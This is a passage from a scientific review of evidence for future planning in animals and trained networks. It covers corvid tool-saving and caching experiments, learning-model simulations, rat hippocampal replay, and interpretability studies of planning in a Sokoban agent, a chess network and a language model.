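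Scarf and colleagues report another argument that Osvath made in the earlier debate over apes. If an animal chose the tool merely by association, the tool should become less attractive over the trials, because taking it brings no immediate food. But on most trials the tool did eventually bring food, which could renew its value.

The two sides still disagree. Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) answered the critics in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*. In *A theory stuck in evolutionary and historical time* (2019), they complained that a theory of how animals represent time had misdescribed their results. The second-tool control used with apes would address the critics' objection more directly. A raven that already has a working stone gains nothing from another, so a raven that plans should take the food instead.

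### Crows that had to choose between useful tools

Boeckle and colleagues designed their experiment to remove the tool's advantage. The team, which included the sceptics Taylor and Suddendorf as well as Clayton, published its plan in advance.

The researchers kept wild New Caledonian crows in an aviary for five months. The birds learned to get meat from three kinds of apparatus, using a stick for a tube, a stone for a collapsing platform, and a hook for a dispenser. Each object was useful for only one apparatus.

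The crows then learned a fixed sequence of events with the tube. They saw it for one minute and moved to the next compartment. Five minutes later they could choose one object from a box containing the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball and a piece of food. Ten minutes after that, the door to the tube opened. On some trials the tube held meat and the box held apple, which the crows like less, so the best choice was the stick. On other trials the tube held apple and the box held meat, so the best choice was to eat the meat.

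Of the nine crows that began training, three failed to learn the tools and two did not master the sequence. The other four were tested on the same sequence, with the platform or the dispenser in place of the tube. Each crow had ten trials, alternating between the two apparatuses. The crows had never chosen a tool for either apparatus after such a delay. If they had chosen by past reward, they should have taken the stick, which had recently brought the most food.

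One crow chose correctly nine times, two chose correctly seven times, and the fourth only three times. A crow choosing at random among five objects would be right about twice. The crows never took the ball or the apple and may have learned to ignore them, so Boeckle and colleagues repeated the analysis as if there had been only three options. The same three crows were still above chance. A crow guessing among three objects would score seven or more about 2% of the time. If it had also ruled out the stick and guessed between the stone and the hook, it would score seven or more about 17% of the time, but nine correct choices would still be unlikely, at about 1%.

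This is the strictest of the four main studies because the apparatus was out of sight, the alternatives included other rewarded tools, and the test combined familiar parts in a new way. The result still depends on three crows that each had ten trials rather than one, although they showed no sign of improving during the test.

Because the tasks alternated, a crow could also have done well by avoiding the tool it had used last time, whether or not it remembered which apparatus it had seen. Training might have encouraged this, because the best choice there also alternated, between the stick and the meat. An irregular order of tasks would have removed this possibility.

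Even a crow that remembered the apparatus might not have been thinking ahead. It had learned that stones go with the platform and hooks with the dispenser, so after seeing the platform it could choose the stone because it associated the two. This requires remembering the platform for five minutes, but not representing the door opening ten minutes later. Boeckle and colleagues cannot completely rule out associative learning, though they think it unlikely given the delays and the new combinations. Their study also drew a published critique, which Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2021) answered in *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour*.

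Two other experiments required animals to do more than save an object. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) had crows use one tool to get another, with each stage out of sight of the others. The crows also had to avoid an apparatus containing a useless tool. In *Apes produce tools for future use*, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans prepared tools before getting access to an apparatus for a limited time. In both experiments, the animals had to produce an intermediate result before they could reach the food, which is closer to carrying out a multi-stage plan than picking an object from a tray is.

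### Beyond the food-storing habit

Tool saving avoids the main weakness of the caching experiments, because a bird cannot work out which tool fits a platform by following a rule for hiding nuts. Evolved habits still play some part in the tests, since Kabadayi and Osvath's ravens saved their stones and tokens by hiding them. In *Ravens pass tests of planning ahead in unnatural tasks*, Milius quotes Dufour's observation that food-storing birds naturally keep track of what they hide and where. Dufour still found the birds' flexibility remarkable.

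New Caledonian crows, by contrast, make and use tools in the wild, though not, as far as is known, stone ones. Even so, using a tool may itself appeal to them. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (Veit, Browning and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which these crows judged ambiguous situations more optimistically after using tools, which suggests that they enjoy it. A crow that takes a tool instead of a piece of apple may therefore be giving up less than it seems.

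The ravens are better evidence than Raby's jays of planning in Dung's minimal sense. Even on the critics' account, a raven took the stone because it had learned that the stone led to food, which is a learned sensitivity to instrumental value. Whether the birds plan in the narrower sense remains disputed. Veit and colleagues write that the learning and problem-solving of crows and their relatives rival those of great apes. Suddendorf and Redshaw, in *Peeking ahead in space and time*, list planning among the capacities that not all land animals share, which is compatible with some crows having it.

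Redshaw suggested a more direct test when the raven study came out, and Boeckle and colleagues later recommended something similar for crows. The experimenter destroys the apparatus in front of the bird before offering the tools. The stone is still associated with past rewards and with the platform, so a bird that chooses by either association should take it, while a bird that works out what it could use the stone for should take the apple.

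## Simulations that reproduce the animal results without planning

Critics of the raven study argued that a bird might take the stone simply because stones had brought it food before. Their verbal argument left unclear how often such a bird would take the stone, or what it would do if the tray also held a piece of food. Researchers can get definite answers by programming simulated animals with a learning rule, putting them through the same training and tests as the real animals, and comparing the choices.

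If a simulation matches the animal results, its rule would be enough to produce the behaviour, but the animals may not use that rule, because a different mechanism could produce the behaviour too. A mismatch can be more informative because it counts against the rule, at least in the form the researchers simulated. A match is weaker evidence for the rule when the researchers had more freedom to adjust it until it fitted.

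### How a stone becomes worth picking up

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated Mulcahy and Call's experiments with apes and Kabadayi and Osvath's with ravens. His model stores two kinds of number. One, v, is the value of an action in a given situation, such as picking up a stone that is within reach. The other, w, is the learned value of the situation itself. After each action, both numbers move towards the value of whatever came next:

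change in v = α × (u′ + w′ − v)

change in w = α × (u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of the new situation, which is high if it contains food, and w′ is its learned value. The learning rate is α, as in Q-learning, but the model does not discount later rewards. The w values represent conditioned reinforcement, so as the box gains value, actions that lead to it gain value too.

Lind set α at 0.2, the value of the good food at 6, and the starting value of every action at 1. The ravens had at least eight training trials with the stone and 35 with the token. The table shows the resulting values, assuming that on every trial the bird picks up the object, meets the box or the bartering experimenter, and uses the object to get food. It omits the small cost Lind attached to each action.

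| Training trials | Learned value of the box or experimenter | Value of picking up the object | Value of picking it up without conditioned reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 1.14 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 4.99 | 3.15 | 0.17 |
| 35 | 6.00 | 5.98 | 0.00 |

The value of picking up the object falls at first, because the box has no value yet, and then rises as the box's value rises. After eight trials, picking up the object has a value of 3.15, more than the value of 2 that Lind gave the small piece of food on the tray. A raven with these values will usually leave the food and take the stone, and an observer might well call this self-control.

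Lind also simulated a learner without conditioned reinforcement. For this learner, the value of picking up a stone only falls, because doing so never brings food immediately. The learner did not come to prefer the useful objects, and it took the small piece of food more and more often. Among associative explanations, his results therefore support only one in which value passes back from the food to earlier steps, as it did from the food to the gate.

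The model is more likely to choose actions with higher values. At Lind's setting, an action is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one whose value is lower by 1. The simulated ravens therefore make some mistakes, but they are more than 50 times as likely to choose a token worth 5.98 as food worth 2.

### What Lind's model matched and missed

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each study with the same learning settings. Like the real animals, they chose the useful object more often than the useless ones. The values built up in training favoured the right object from the start, so the ravens' correct choices on their first trials are much less surprising than they would be for a bird choosing at random.

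The simulated ravens also did better than the simulated apes. The real ravens had more training than the real apes. Unlike the apes, they had also handled the useless objects beforehand without reward, which in the model lowers the value of taking them. Like the real apes, the simulated apes improved over the trials with the first tool, a tube, and did worse when the experimenters switched to a hook.

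The simulated ravens also chose the stone or token more reliably when the wait was short, a difference that Kabadayi and Osvath had taken as evidence of foresight. The simulated birds did not use the length of the wait in their decisions. Lind explains that with the longer wait, taking the object from the tray earned nothing at the time, and the bird got food only when it picked up the object again later, so only every second choice of the object could bring a reward. With the short wait, every choice could lead straight to food, which kept the object's stored value higher.

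The model matched some results less well. The simulated ravens chose the stone less often than the real ones. Lind suggests this may be because ravens raised by humans have long experience with objects and experiments. When the tray also held food, the real ravens' performance with the token dropped further than the model's.

The model fit worst in a control experiment in which apes were rewarded for bringing back a suitable tool but did not have to use it. The apes brought one back only 2 times out of 16, less often than the simulated apes did. Mulcahy and Call had included this experiment to rule out simple conditioning, the kind of explanation the model offers. Lind replies that the reward came long after the apes picked up the tool, which would make the connection hard to learn. He also points out that two of the four apes never attempted the problem. A larger penalty for carrying the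 tool would improve the fit, but a penalty chosen after seeing the result is not good evidence for the model until it predicts something new.

Lind compared his simulations with average scores without calculating a formal measure of fit, because nobody knows what values the real animals started with. He also assumed that the animals already knew how to hold objects and move between rooms. The model therefore explains which object an animal picks, but not why the animal still has it an hour or a night later. This leaves out a substantial part of the task, since many of Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees and all of the macaques failed to save their tools.

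According to Lind, his simulated animals nevertheless meet a definition of flexible planning that Osvath and Kabadayi gave in their reply to earlier critics. They defined it as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope", in areas for which the animal has no inborn predisposition. A simulated raven picks up a stone while the box is out of sight and later gets food as a result, but it does not represent the box's return or compare possible futures. This definition is too broad to distinguish planning from the use of stored values.

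### A simulated jay with hunger and memory

Lind did not try to simulate caching, which depends on changing appetites that his model lacks. Brea and Gerstner (2019) modelled 22 caching experiments in *A Memory-Augmented Reinforcement Learning Model of Food Caching Behaviour in Birds*. They extended this work to 28 experiments and 1,568 data points in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, written with Clayton, who had worked on Raby's original study. Their simulated birds could eat, hide food, inspect a tray or do something else. The main version, the Plastic Caching Model, has three parts.

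The first is hunger, which has a separate level for each food. A bird's hunger for peanuts falls while it digests peanuts and slowly rises afterwards.

The second part is a memory of what the bird hid, where and when. Hiding a food links the features of the tray to that food, and the link moves through a series of seven layers as the days pass. Seeing the tray again activates the memory of the food, and the layer in which this happens indicates how long ago the bird hid it.

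In one of the more demanding memory experiments, jays hid peanuts and crickets in a different tray on each of three days. They got each tray back three days after filling it, and found that the crickets in the first two had decayed. When they got the third tray, they searched less for crickets than for peanuts, although they had not yet found a bad cricket there. In the model, each decayed cricket lowers the expected freshness of all three-day-old crickets, including those in the third tray.

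The third part is a set of caching weights. Each combination of a food and a place has a weight w between 0 and 1, and the bird is more likely to hide that food there if the weight is high. The weight changes when the bird later looks for what it hid:

- If the food is fresh, w rises by α × (current preference for eating the food) × (1 − w).
- If the food is missing or spoiled, w falls by α × w, with different learning rates for the two cases.

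The memory allows this learning to work across long delays. Seeing the tray makes the bird recall the hidden food and reactivates the connections that influenced its decision to hide it, so the result can strengthen or weaken them days later. This computational version of the mnemonic association hypothesis also suggests how jays could learn to store food that they do not want at the time. The weight for a food rises more if the bird finds that food when it wants it, so after a few recoveries the weights can favour the food that the bird will want later.

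### How the model produces Raby's result

Raby's jays cached only once, so learning at recovery cannot explain their choice of room. The model produces it with a second rule for the caching weights. While a bird is in a place and very hungry for a food, the weight for hiding that food there slowly rises:

change in w per minute = (1 − w) / τ

The constant τ sets how slowly this happens. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner allowed values from 100 to 500 minutes. Suppose τ is 300 minutes, the weight for pine nuts starts at 0.2 in both end rooms, and a jay stays very hungry throughout its two-hour mornings in the room without breakfast. The weight there rises to 0.46 after one morning, 0.64 after two and 0.76 after three. In the other room, the bird soon eats and is no longer hungry enough for the rule to apply, so the weight stays close to 0.2.

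When the jay gets whole pine nuts on the sixth evening, it hides more of them in the room without breakfast. Its current hunger also affects how much it caches, but equally in both rooms. The bird does not need to expect another morning there or to have recovered food from either room.

Raby's second experiment, in which the jays got breakfast in both rooms, rules out an association with hunger in general but not with hunger for a particular food. In the model, a jay that has just eaten peanuts can still be hungry for kibble, so the weight for hiding kibble rises in the peanut room. Likewise, the weight for hiding peanuts rises in the kibble room.

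The hunger rule is one version of compensatory caching. In another, found in Brea and Gerstner's earlier model and in the mechanism that Amodio and colleagues described, the preference for hiding a food somewhere falls if that food is abundant there. Both rules predict more caching in the room without breakfast, so we cannot tell from Raby's result which one a jay might use. Adding a third room that the birds had not visited on the earlier mornings could help distinguish them. If weights rise where a jay is hungry, it should prefer the room without breakfast to the unvisited room, but if weights only fall where food is plentiful, it should treat these two rooms alike.

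### How closely the simulated jays match real ones

The researchers simulated each experiment 1,000 times with the original number of birds. They chose one to three of each experiment's most important statistical tests and counted a simulation as successful only if all of them agreed with the original on whether the result was significant. The Plastic Caching Model succeeded in 48–55% of simulations on average. With ten times as many birds, it reproduced 85–90% of the most significant tests.

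The success rate of about half improves with larger groups, which shows that chance caused much of the failure. Even when every simulated bird follows the same kind of rule, a group of six or eight often fails to show a significant effect. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner suggest that this may be why Martin's experiment with Canada jays, which they list as having six birds, failed to reproduce Raby's result. A small group could easily hide a preference, but its size is a less convincing explanation for birds that preferred the opposite room.

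With fixed caching weights, the model did worse than the full model only on the 11 planning experiments. Also removing its memory impaired it on the 11 memory experiments, and removing hunger impaired it on the five satiety experiments. The remaining experiment was a control that needed neither memory nor learning.

The researchers also built a competing model, the Planning-By-Replay Model, which keeps the hunger and memory parts but replaces the caching weights with a record of past events, including which trays were present, how hungry the bird was and what it found. Before hiding food in a tray, the simulated bird searches the record for earlier occasions that resemble its recent experience. It then replays up to six of the entries that followed, looking for that tray. Having been hungry at the tray or recovered fresh food from it counts towards caching there, and having found the food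 missing or spoiled counts against it. Later entries in the replay count for less.

This rival model comes much closer to planning in the narrow sense, because in it the bird uses a representation of what may happen next to decide what to do. It fitted the experimental results no better than the Plastic Caching Model. This removes one reason for thinking the jays must have planned, but it is not strong evidence against planning, since both models reproduce much the same findings.

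Brea, Clayton and Gerstner also favour the Plastic Caching Model because they can describe how nerve cells might carry it out through known kinds of change in their connections. They have not found a simple way for nerve cells to carry out the replay, which would require a brain to decide what to store, find the relevant memories among a great many, and combine several replays into one decision. They acknowledge that other models of mental time travel are conceivable. A bird might, for example, learn a general model of which rooms have food and search forwards through it, without replaying particular episodes.

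The main limitation is that the researchers fitted the models to each experiment separately. Each model had between 8 and 45 parameters, such as how quickly hunger returns or how strongly a missing store affects the caching weight. Each parameter varied between birds, and the researchers fitted two numbers to describe this variation. Raby's first experiment, in which one room had no breakfast, supplied only five data points, so a good match to that experiment alone is weak evidence for the model. The reduced versions failed even after fitting, so fitting did not make every model succeed, though most of those versions also had fewer parameters to adjust.

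The researchers then tried to fit all 28 experiments with the same settings. None of their simple models captured the large differences between experiments, which they suggest may come from the season or other unmeasured influences. They showed that the same kind of mechanism can reproduce most of the findings if its settings change between experiments, but they did not produce a single population of simulated jays that behaves like the real birds in all of them.

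Lind had less of this freedom because he used the same learning settings for apes and ravens. His comparison was also less demanding, since it covered two studies and relied on broad patterns.

### Replies and tests that could separate the models

Some researchers still interpret the experiments as planning despite the simulations. The year after the caching model appeared, Davies and Clayton described scrub jays as planning for the future, while acknowledging "abundant disagreements" about how to interpret such experiments. Clayton is an author on both papers, and the two are compatible because a bird that could manage without planning may still plan.

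Boeckle and colleagues cite Lind among the sources of doubt about tool-saving experiments, and they responded with an experiment on New Caledonian crows. Lind's model, as he simulated it, should have taken the stick, but three of the four crows mostly chose the tool that fitted the apparatus. The model might do the same if it had a short-term memory of the apparatus that affected the tools' values, so the experiment is clearer evidence against Lind's particular model than against associative learning in general.

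Lind argues that formal models of association are more useful than verbal accounts of higher cognition, because researchers can run them and find out where they fail. This is a good reason to test such models first, but a weaker reason to assume that they are true of ravens, since the devaluation experiments suggest that rats can represent what their actions produce. An animal may have a more complicated mechanism even if a simpler one would be enough for a particular task.

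Lind also recommends testing animals without rewards, as researchers do in devaluation experiments. In the ape and raven studies, most correct choices led to food throughout the tests, which kept the values of the tools high. Researchers could go further by taking a raven away from the box, making the box's food unattractive to it, and then offering it the stone. A raven that chose the stone to get that food should lose interest in the stone, whereas Lind's simulated raven would still take it because the stone's stored value would not have changed.

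Brea, Clayton and Gerstner used their simulations to design an experiment on jays in which the Plastic Caching Model and the Planning-By-Replay Model should behave differently. They expect a moderate number of birds to be enough to tell the models apart. They also ask experimenters to record the time of every action by every bird, because group averages leave too many explanations open.

Another test concerns how birds retrieve memories. In Brea and Gerstner's model, seeing a tray can remind a bird of the worms it hid there, but wanting worms cannot remind it of the tray. Brea and Gerstner accept that evidence of more flexible memory could show their model to be wrong. An experimenter could make a jay want worms while all its trays were out of sight, then let it choose which of several closed rooms to enter. If the jay went straight to the room where it had hidden worms, and the doors gave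 it no cue, the model would need a way to search its memory by food.

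## Evidence from inside brains and trained networks

A jay may hide the same nuts in the same room whether it replays earlier mornings or follows learned caching tendencies, so its behavior alone may not show whether it is planning. Researchers can also look for planning by recording activity inside a brain or network, because a planner should contain some representation of the future it is considering before it acts.

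To look for planning inside a brain or trained network, researchers train a decoder, a statistical tool that translates internal activity into something readable, such as a position in a maze. They check whether the decoded futures match what the animal or program goes on to do. A match alone is not enough to show planning, because a rat that has already decided to turn left may represent the left path as a by-product of its decision. Researchers therefore also alter the activity so that it represents a different future, and see whether the behaviour changes to fit.

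### Sequences that run ahead of a rat

In rats, researchers usually decode place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. They record many of these cells while the rat explores to learn which combination of active cells matches each spot. They can then look for moments when the active combination matches a spot other than the rat's current one.

Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded from the CA3 region of the hippocampus in rats on mazes with T-shaped junctions. As a rat made its decision, the position decoded from its neural activity swept ahead of it, first down one path and then down the other. *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* adds that this happened at the junction where a wrong choice had the worst consequences, while the rats were turning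 their heads from side to side. Edward Tolman had found that rats turned their heads this way more while learning to tell a black curtain from a white one, and less once they knew the task well. This pattern would be expected if rats deliberate at first and act from habit later.

The sweeps occur during theta, a brain rhythm that is strong while a rat explores. In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) found that hippocampal activity alternated between representing two upcoming paths eight times a second. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation became stronger as the rats approached the decision point, but it did not appear to directly control which path they took.

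Wikenheiser and Redish (2015), in *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals*, related theta sequences to the rat's goal at the time. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials*, rats had to stop at a remembered place on a circular track, and their sequences were less compressed in time when they were running towards a wrong place. Comparing options would require something like these sweeps, since both paths appear before the choice. But these results do not show that the rat evaluates what lies at the end of each path, or that its choice depends on the sweep.

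### Whether replay depicts the plan or the past

Place cells also fire in sequence when a rat pauses. During sharp-wave ripples, which are brief bursts of fast activity in the hippocampus, the cells for places along a path can fire in order within about a tenth of a second. Researchers call this replay because they first saw it repeat routes the animal had taken.

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, tested whether place cell activity in the hippocampus could show a route a rat was about to take. Four rats searched for liquid chocolate in an arena two metres square with 36 wells. The chocolate's location alternated between an unpredictable well and a home well, which stayed the same throughout each day but changed from day to day. The researchers recorded up to 250 neurons at once.

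When a rat was away from home, its sequences ended at the home well more often than at any other, and they matched the path it was about to take better than the path it had just taken. This was true even in the first 19 trials of each day, when every run home began from a different well, so the rats were not just replaying a run they had already made. The sequences also matched the rat's future path better than the direction it was facing, so they did not simply represent whatever lay in front of it. However, the arena had no barriers, so the rats never had to work out a detour, and Pfeiffer and Foster leave open whether such sequences can find the best path around obstacles.

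Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, proposed instead that replay in earlier experiments might have reflected past reward, because the rats had mostly run to places where they had been rewarded repeatedly. To separate past reward from planning, the team built a maze with eight arms. Only one arm at a time gave a large reward, and after the rat had earned 4 to 15 rewards there, the large reward moved to another arm without warning. On each trial, the rat had to hold its nose in a port for 2 to 20 seconds before choosing an arm, which gave it time to plan.

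During these pauses, the four rats replayed the previous goal more than any other single arm. While they were searching for a new goal, the previous one made up roughly 20% of their arm replay, compared with the 12.5% expected if they had replayed all eight arms equally. They kept replaying an old goal through at least two more goal changes, long after they had stopped visiting it unusually often. Their replay also favoured arms they had not visited recently. Replay of the arm they were about to choose increased only slightly, and not in every rat.

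The trial-by-trial results are stronger evidence against the planning hypothesis. Rats replayed the correct arm no less before wrong choices than before right ones. A statistical model that used the content of replay to distinguish right choices from wrong ones did little better than chance. Rats were neither more nor less likely to go to the old goal after replaying it. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay helps store and maintain memories, particularly of rewarding places and places the animal has not visited recently.

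Their explanation covers part of Pfeiffer and Foster's result, because replay of the current goal became consistently more frequent only after a rat had received five or more rewards there. But when the rats were about to go somewhere other than home, their sequences matched that path and represented home less, and reward history alone would not make replay change with the next run. Replay may also help more in the open arena, which required a new route from each starting point, than in the eight-armed maze, which required a rat to remember one arm.

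A human study supports this division of labour. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After learning the result, they instead replayed paths they had recently visited less often. But further evidence from rats supports Gillespie's side. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, rats had to avoid arms where they got a shock. Nearly all their replay occurred at the reward sites between trials, and very little occurred at the choice point, where a planner would be expected to need it.

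### What interventions in rats have tested

Miller and colleagues adapted the two-step task for rats and found that temporarily silencing the dorsal hippocampus made the rats' choices less model-based. This is good evidence that the region contributes to planning, but silencing it removes sweeps, replay and ordinary memory together, so it is unclear which of them planning depends on.

A more selective method is to detect ripples as they begin and interrupt them with electrical stimulation. Pfeiffer and Foster cite work in which doing this to awake rats impaired their working memory, the ability to keep recent information in mind, but not their memory for facts about the task that stayed the same. The rats evidently needed something that happens during ripples. But the stimulation interrupted ripples regardless of what they depicted, so the experiments did not test whether replaying the left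 arm makes a rat go left.

Testing whether these sequences determine where a rat goes would require manipulating their content. An experimenter could decode each sequence as it happens, interrupt only those that run down the left arm, and see whether the rat turns left less often. Inducing a sequence towards an arm that the rat was not going to choose would be an even better test. None of the recording studies above did either. They show that rats represent places ahead of them, and sometimes the path they are about to take, but not that these representations determine where the rats go.

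### Barcodes in a food-storing bird

Chettih, Mackevicius and colleagues (2024), in *Barcoding of episodic memories in the hippocampus of a food-caching bird*, recorded from black-capped chickadees as they hid sunflower seeds in an arena 76 centimetres square, with 128 hiding places under rubber flaps. A bird typically made between 68 and 149 caches per session.

Whenever a chickadee hid a seed, most of the excitatory neurons recorded in its hippocampus fell silent and a few fired strongly. Chettih and colleagues call this pattern a barcode. Barcodes differed even between hiding places about five centimetres apart, where place cell activity was similar. They also differed each time the bird reused a hiding place, so each barcode was specific to the event as well as the location. When the bird later retrieved the seed, the barcode from hiding it returned, and the match was closer than with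 barcodes from earlier or later caches at the same site. The match persisted after 45 minutes.

A bird could use this kind of memory to plan, but the recordings do not show it doing so. The barcode began to return about a quarter of a second before the chickadee's beak touched the flap, when the bird was already at the flap. A bird that decides where to fly by thinking of its stores would have to recall them from further away. Chettih and colleagues say they have not tested this.

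Smulders and Cheng (2025), in *What is the nature of cache memory in Parids?*, argue that the timing fits cued recall, in which seeing the hiding place brings back the memory, better than free recall, in which the bird can remember a store without seeing it. They think cued recall would serve these birds well, since the birds hide food where they regularly forage and will come across their stores anyway. They also caution that Chettih and colleagues averaged over many retrievals, aligned to the bird's arrival. If a chickadee recalled one store ten seconds before arriving and another three seconds before, the average could hide both. Smulders and Cheng recommend searching the 20 seconds or so before each retrieval separately for signs of recall, ideally at moments when the bird is not looking at the site.

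The chickadee recordings so far fit Brea and Gerstner's model of jays, which also has only cued recall. They do not rule out a more flexible memory, and *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus* describes one way barcodes could bind the parts of a memory together. If so, a bird that wanted a seed could, in principle, use the thought of the seed to recall its location.

### A network that learned to plan in Sokoban

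Researchers have far better access to an artificial network than to a brain. They can read all of its activity, change any part of it, and run the same situation again. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) used this access to test whether a model-free agent had learned to plan.

The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It can't pull boxes, so a single wrong move, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make the level unsolvable. The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of recurrent network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its internal activity is arranged in a grid that matches the squares of the board. The version Bush studied has three layers and updates each one three times before every move. It has no built-in model of the game or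 search procedure, and it learned from 250 million moves of practice.

Guez and colleagues already suspected that the agent was planning, because it learned from relatively little data, coped with different numbers of boxes and did better with extra time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that the agent solved 4.7% more levels when it received the first view of the board ten times before playing. However, a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same performance.

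Bush and colleagues defined planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and being influenced by them when acting. This definition doesn't require a separate world model. They guessed that an agent that plans this way would track, for every square, the direction from which it would next step onto the square, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if ever.

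To look for these predictions, they trained linear probes, simple decoders that compute a weighted sum of activity for each possible answer. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that a layer holds for one square. The probes did much better than similar ones trained on the raw board, so the information came from the agent's processing rather than from the probes themselves. Across the whole board, the decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps.

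The agent also developed its routes before it moved. In some levels, it began with an obvious route that would not work and replaced it with a longer one. It extended several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. This resembles bidirectional search, which greatly reduces the number of sequences to consider when the goal is known. With three options at every step, searching ten steps from one end means considering 3¹⁰ (59,049) sequences, whereas searching five steps from each end means considering 2 × 3⁵ (486).

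When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates, its decoded plan better predicted what it later did. Among copies of the agent saved during training, those that represented the two predictions more accurately gained more from extra thinking time, which suggests that the extra time helps by improving the agent's plans.

### Redirecting the agent

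Bush and colleagues then changed the plans. A probe's weights for an answer such as "never" form a direction in the agent's activity, and adding that direction at a square pushes the agent towards representing the answer there:

new activity = old activity + weights for the chosen answer

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They then changed the network's activations, adding the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for a single arrow at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. They tested 200 levels where the agent had two routes to choose from and 200 where a box could be pushed along either of two routes. For comparison, they repeated the tests with random vectors of similar size.

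| Layer altered | Agent takes the long route | With random directions | Box takes the long route | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, though their success varied a lot, so disturbing the short route was sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The clearest result is for boxes in the last layer, where the success rate was 80.6%, against 4.1% for random directions. The researchers supplied only the first arrow of the long route, and in their examples the agent filled in the rest of the plan itself. This would be hard to explain if the decoded arrows were only a by-product of the agent's choices.

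There is less evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, and it consists mainly of examples in which the agent replaces a poor route with a better one. A process that extended every possible route and let the blocked ones fade would produce similar examples, although that could reasonably be called a form of evaluation. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives a more mechanical account, in which many of the network's channels directly represent a tendency to move in a given direction, either soon or later on. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had also found that the agent's plans affect its behaviour and improve with more computation, and that the agent learns to "pace" before acting.

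This is planning by the broad definition that Bush and colleagues use. It also comes close to planning in the narrower sense, because the agent's actions depend on represented moves and their effects on the boxes. Model-free training can therefore produce more than stored values, though it does not necessarily do so. DRC is well suited to Sokoban because its grid matches the board and its repeated updates give it time to extend a route. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

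### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine similar to AlphaZero. The full engine searches, but its policy network can also choose a move in a single forward pass, without search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes the version researchers have studied, which has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters and keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares.

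In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network considers later moves. They chose puzzles that are difficult to solve without looking ahead, replaced the network's activity on one square with activity from a slightly altered puzzle, and measured how much less the network favoured the right move. Replacing the activity on most squares made little difference. The effect was unusually large for the square where the player would move next after the opponent's reply (the third move of the sequence), comparable to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Certain parts of the network carry information from that square back to the square of the first move, so a later move affects the choice of an earlier one.

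A network can look ahead without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these tests on puzzles that the network "forgets", and argues that learned preferences override look-ahead that is still operating. Finding a plan inside a network, or in a rat's replay, therefore does not show that the plan controls behavior on a given occasion.

Leela's look-ahead arose from training of the AlphaZero kind, in which the network learns to match the moves selected by a search. This is close to Butlin's case of a copy trained on recordings of another agent, which he does not count as an agent in its own right. If the two cases are alike, a network could represent future moves and use them without having learned sensitivity to instrumental value in his sense.

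### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Language models write one word at a time, but they can plan a rhyme before starting the line that ends with it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, its activity represented possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". It then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit".

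When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. The planned word therefore shaped the words before it. As in the Sokoban intervention, the researchers changed a represented end point and the model produced new steps towards it.

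The result is evidence that a system trained to produce the next word can plan beyond that word. But the planning spans only a single line of verse, and the result does not show that the model compares whole lines before choosing one. Training on text prediction could encourage such planning, since human poets choose their words with the rhyme in mind. But Claude had also received further training, and the experiment does not show which part of its training was responsible.

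### When success implies a world model

All this work depends on examining the internals of a particular system. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues instead proved that any agent that is good enough at enough goals must contain a model of its environment, meaning an approximation of the transition probabilities, T(s,a,s′).

The theorem concerns goal-conditioned agents, which receive a goal as an input and choose their actions accordingly. It assumes an environment with a limited number of states, which the agent can observe fully and move between, and with probabilities that do not change. The goals can have several stages, up to a maximum depth of n. For each of them, the agent must come close to the best possible performance:

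P(agent reaches the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest probability any agent could achieve)

Here δ is the failure rate. With δ at 0.1, an agent has to succeed at least 90% as often as an ideal agent.

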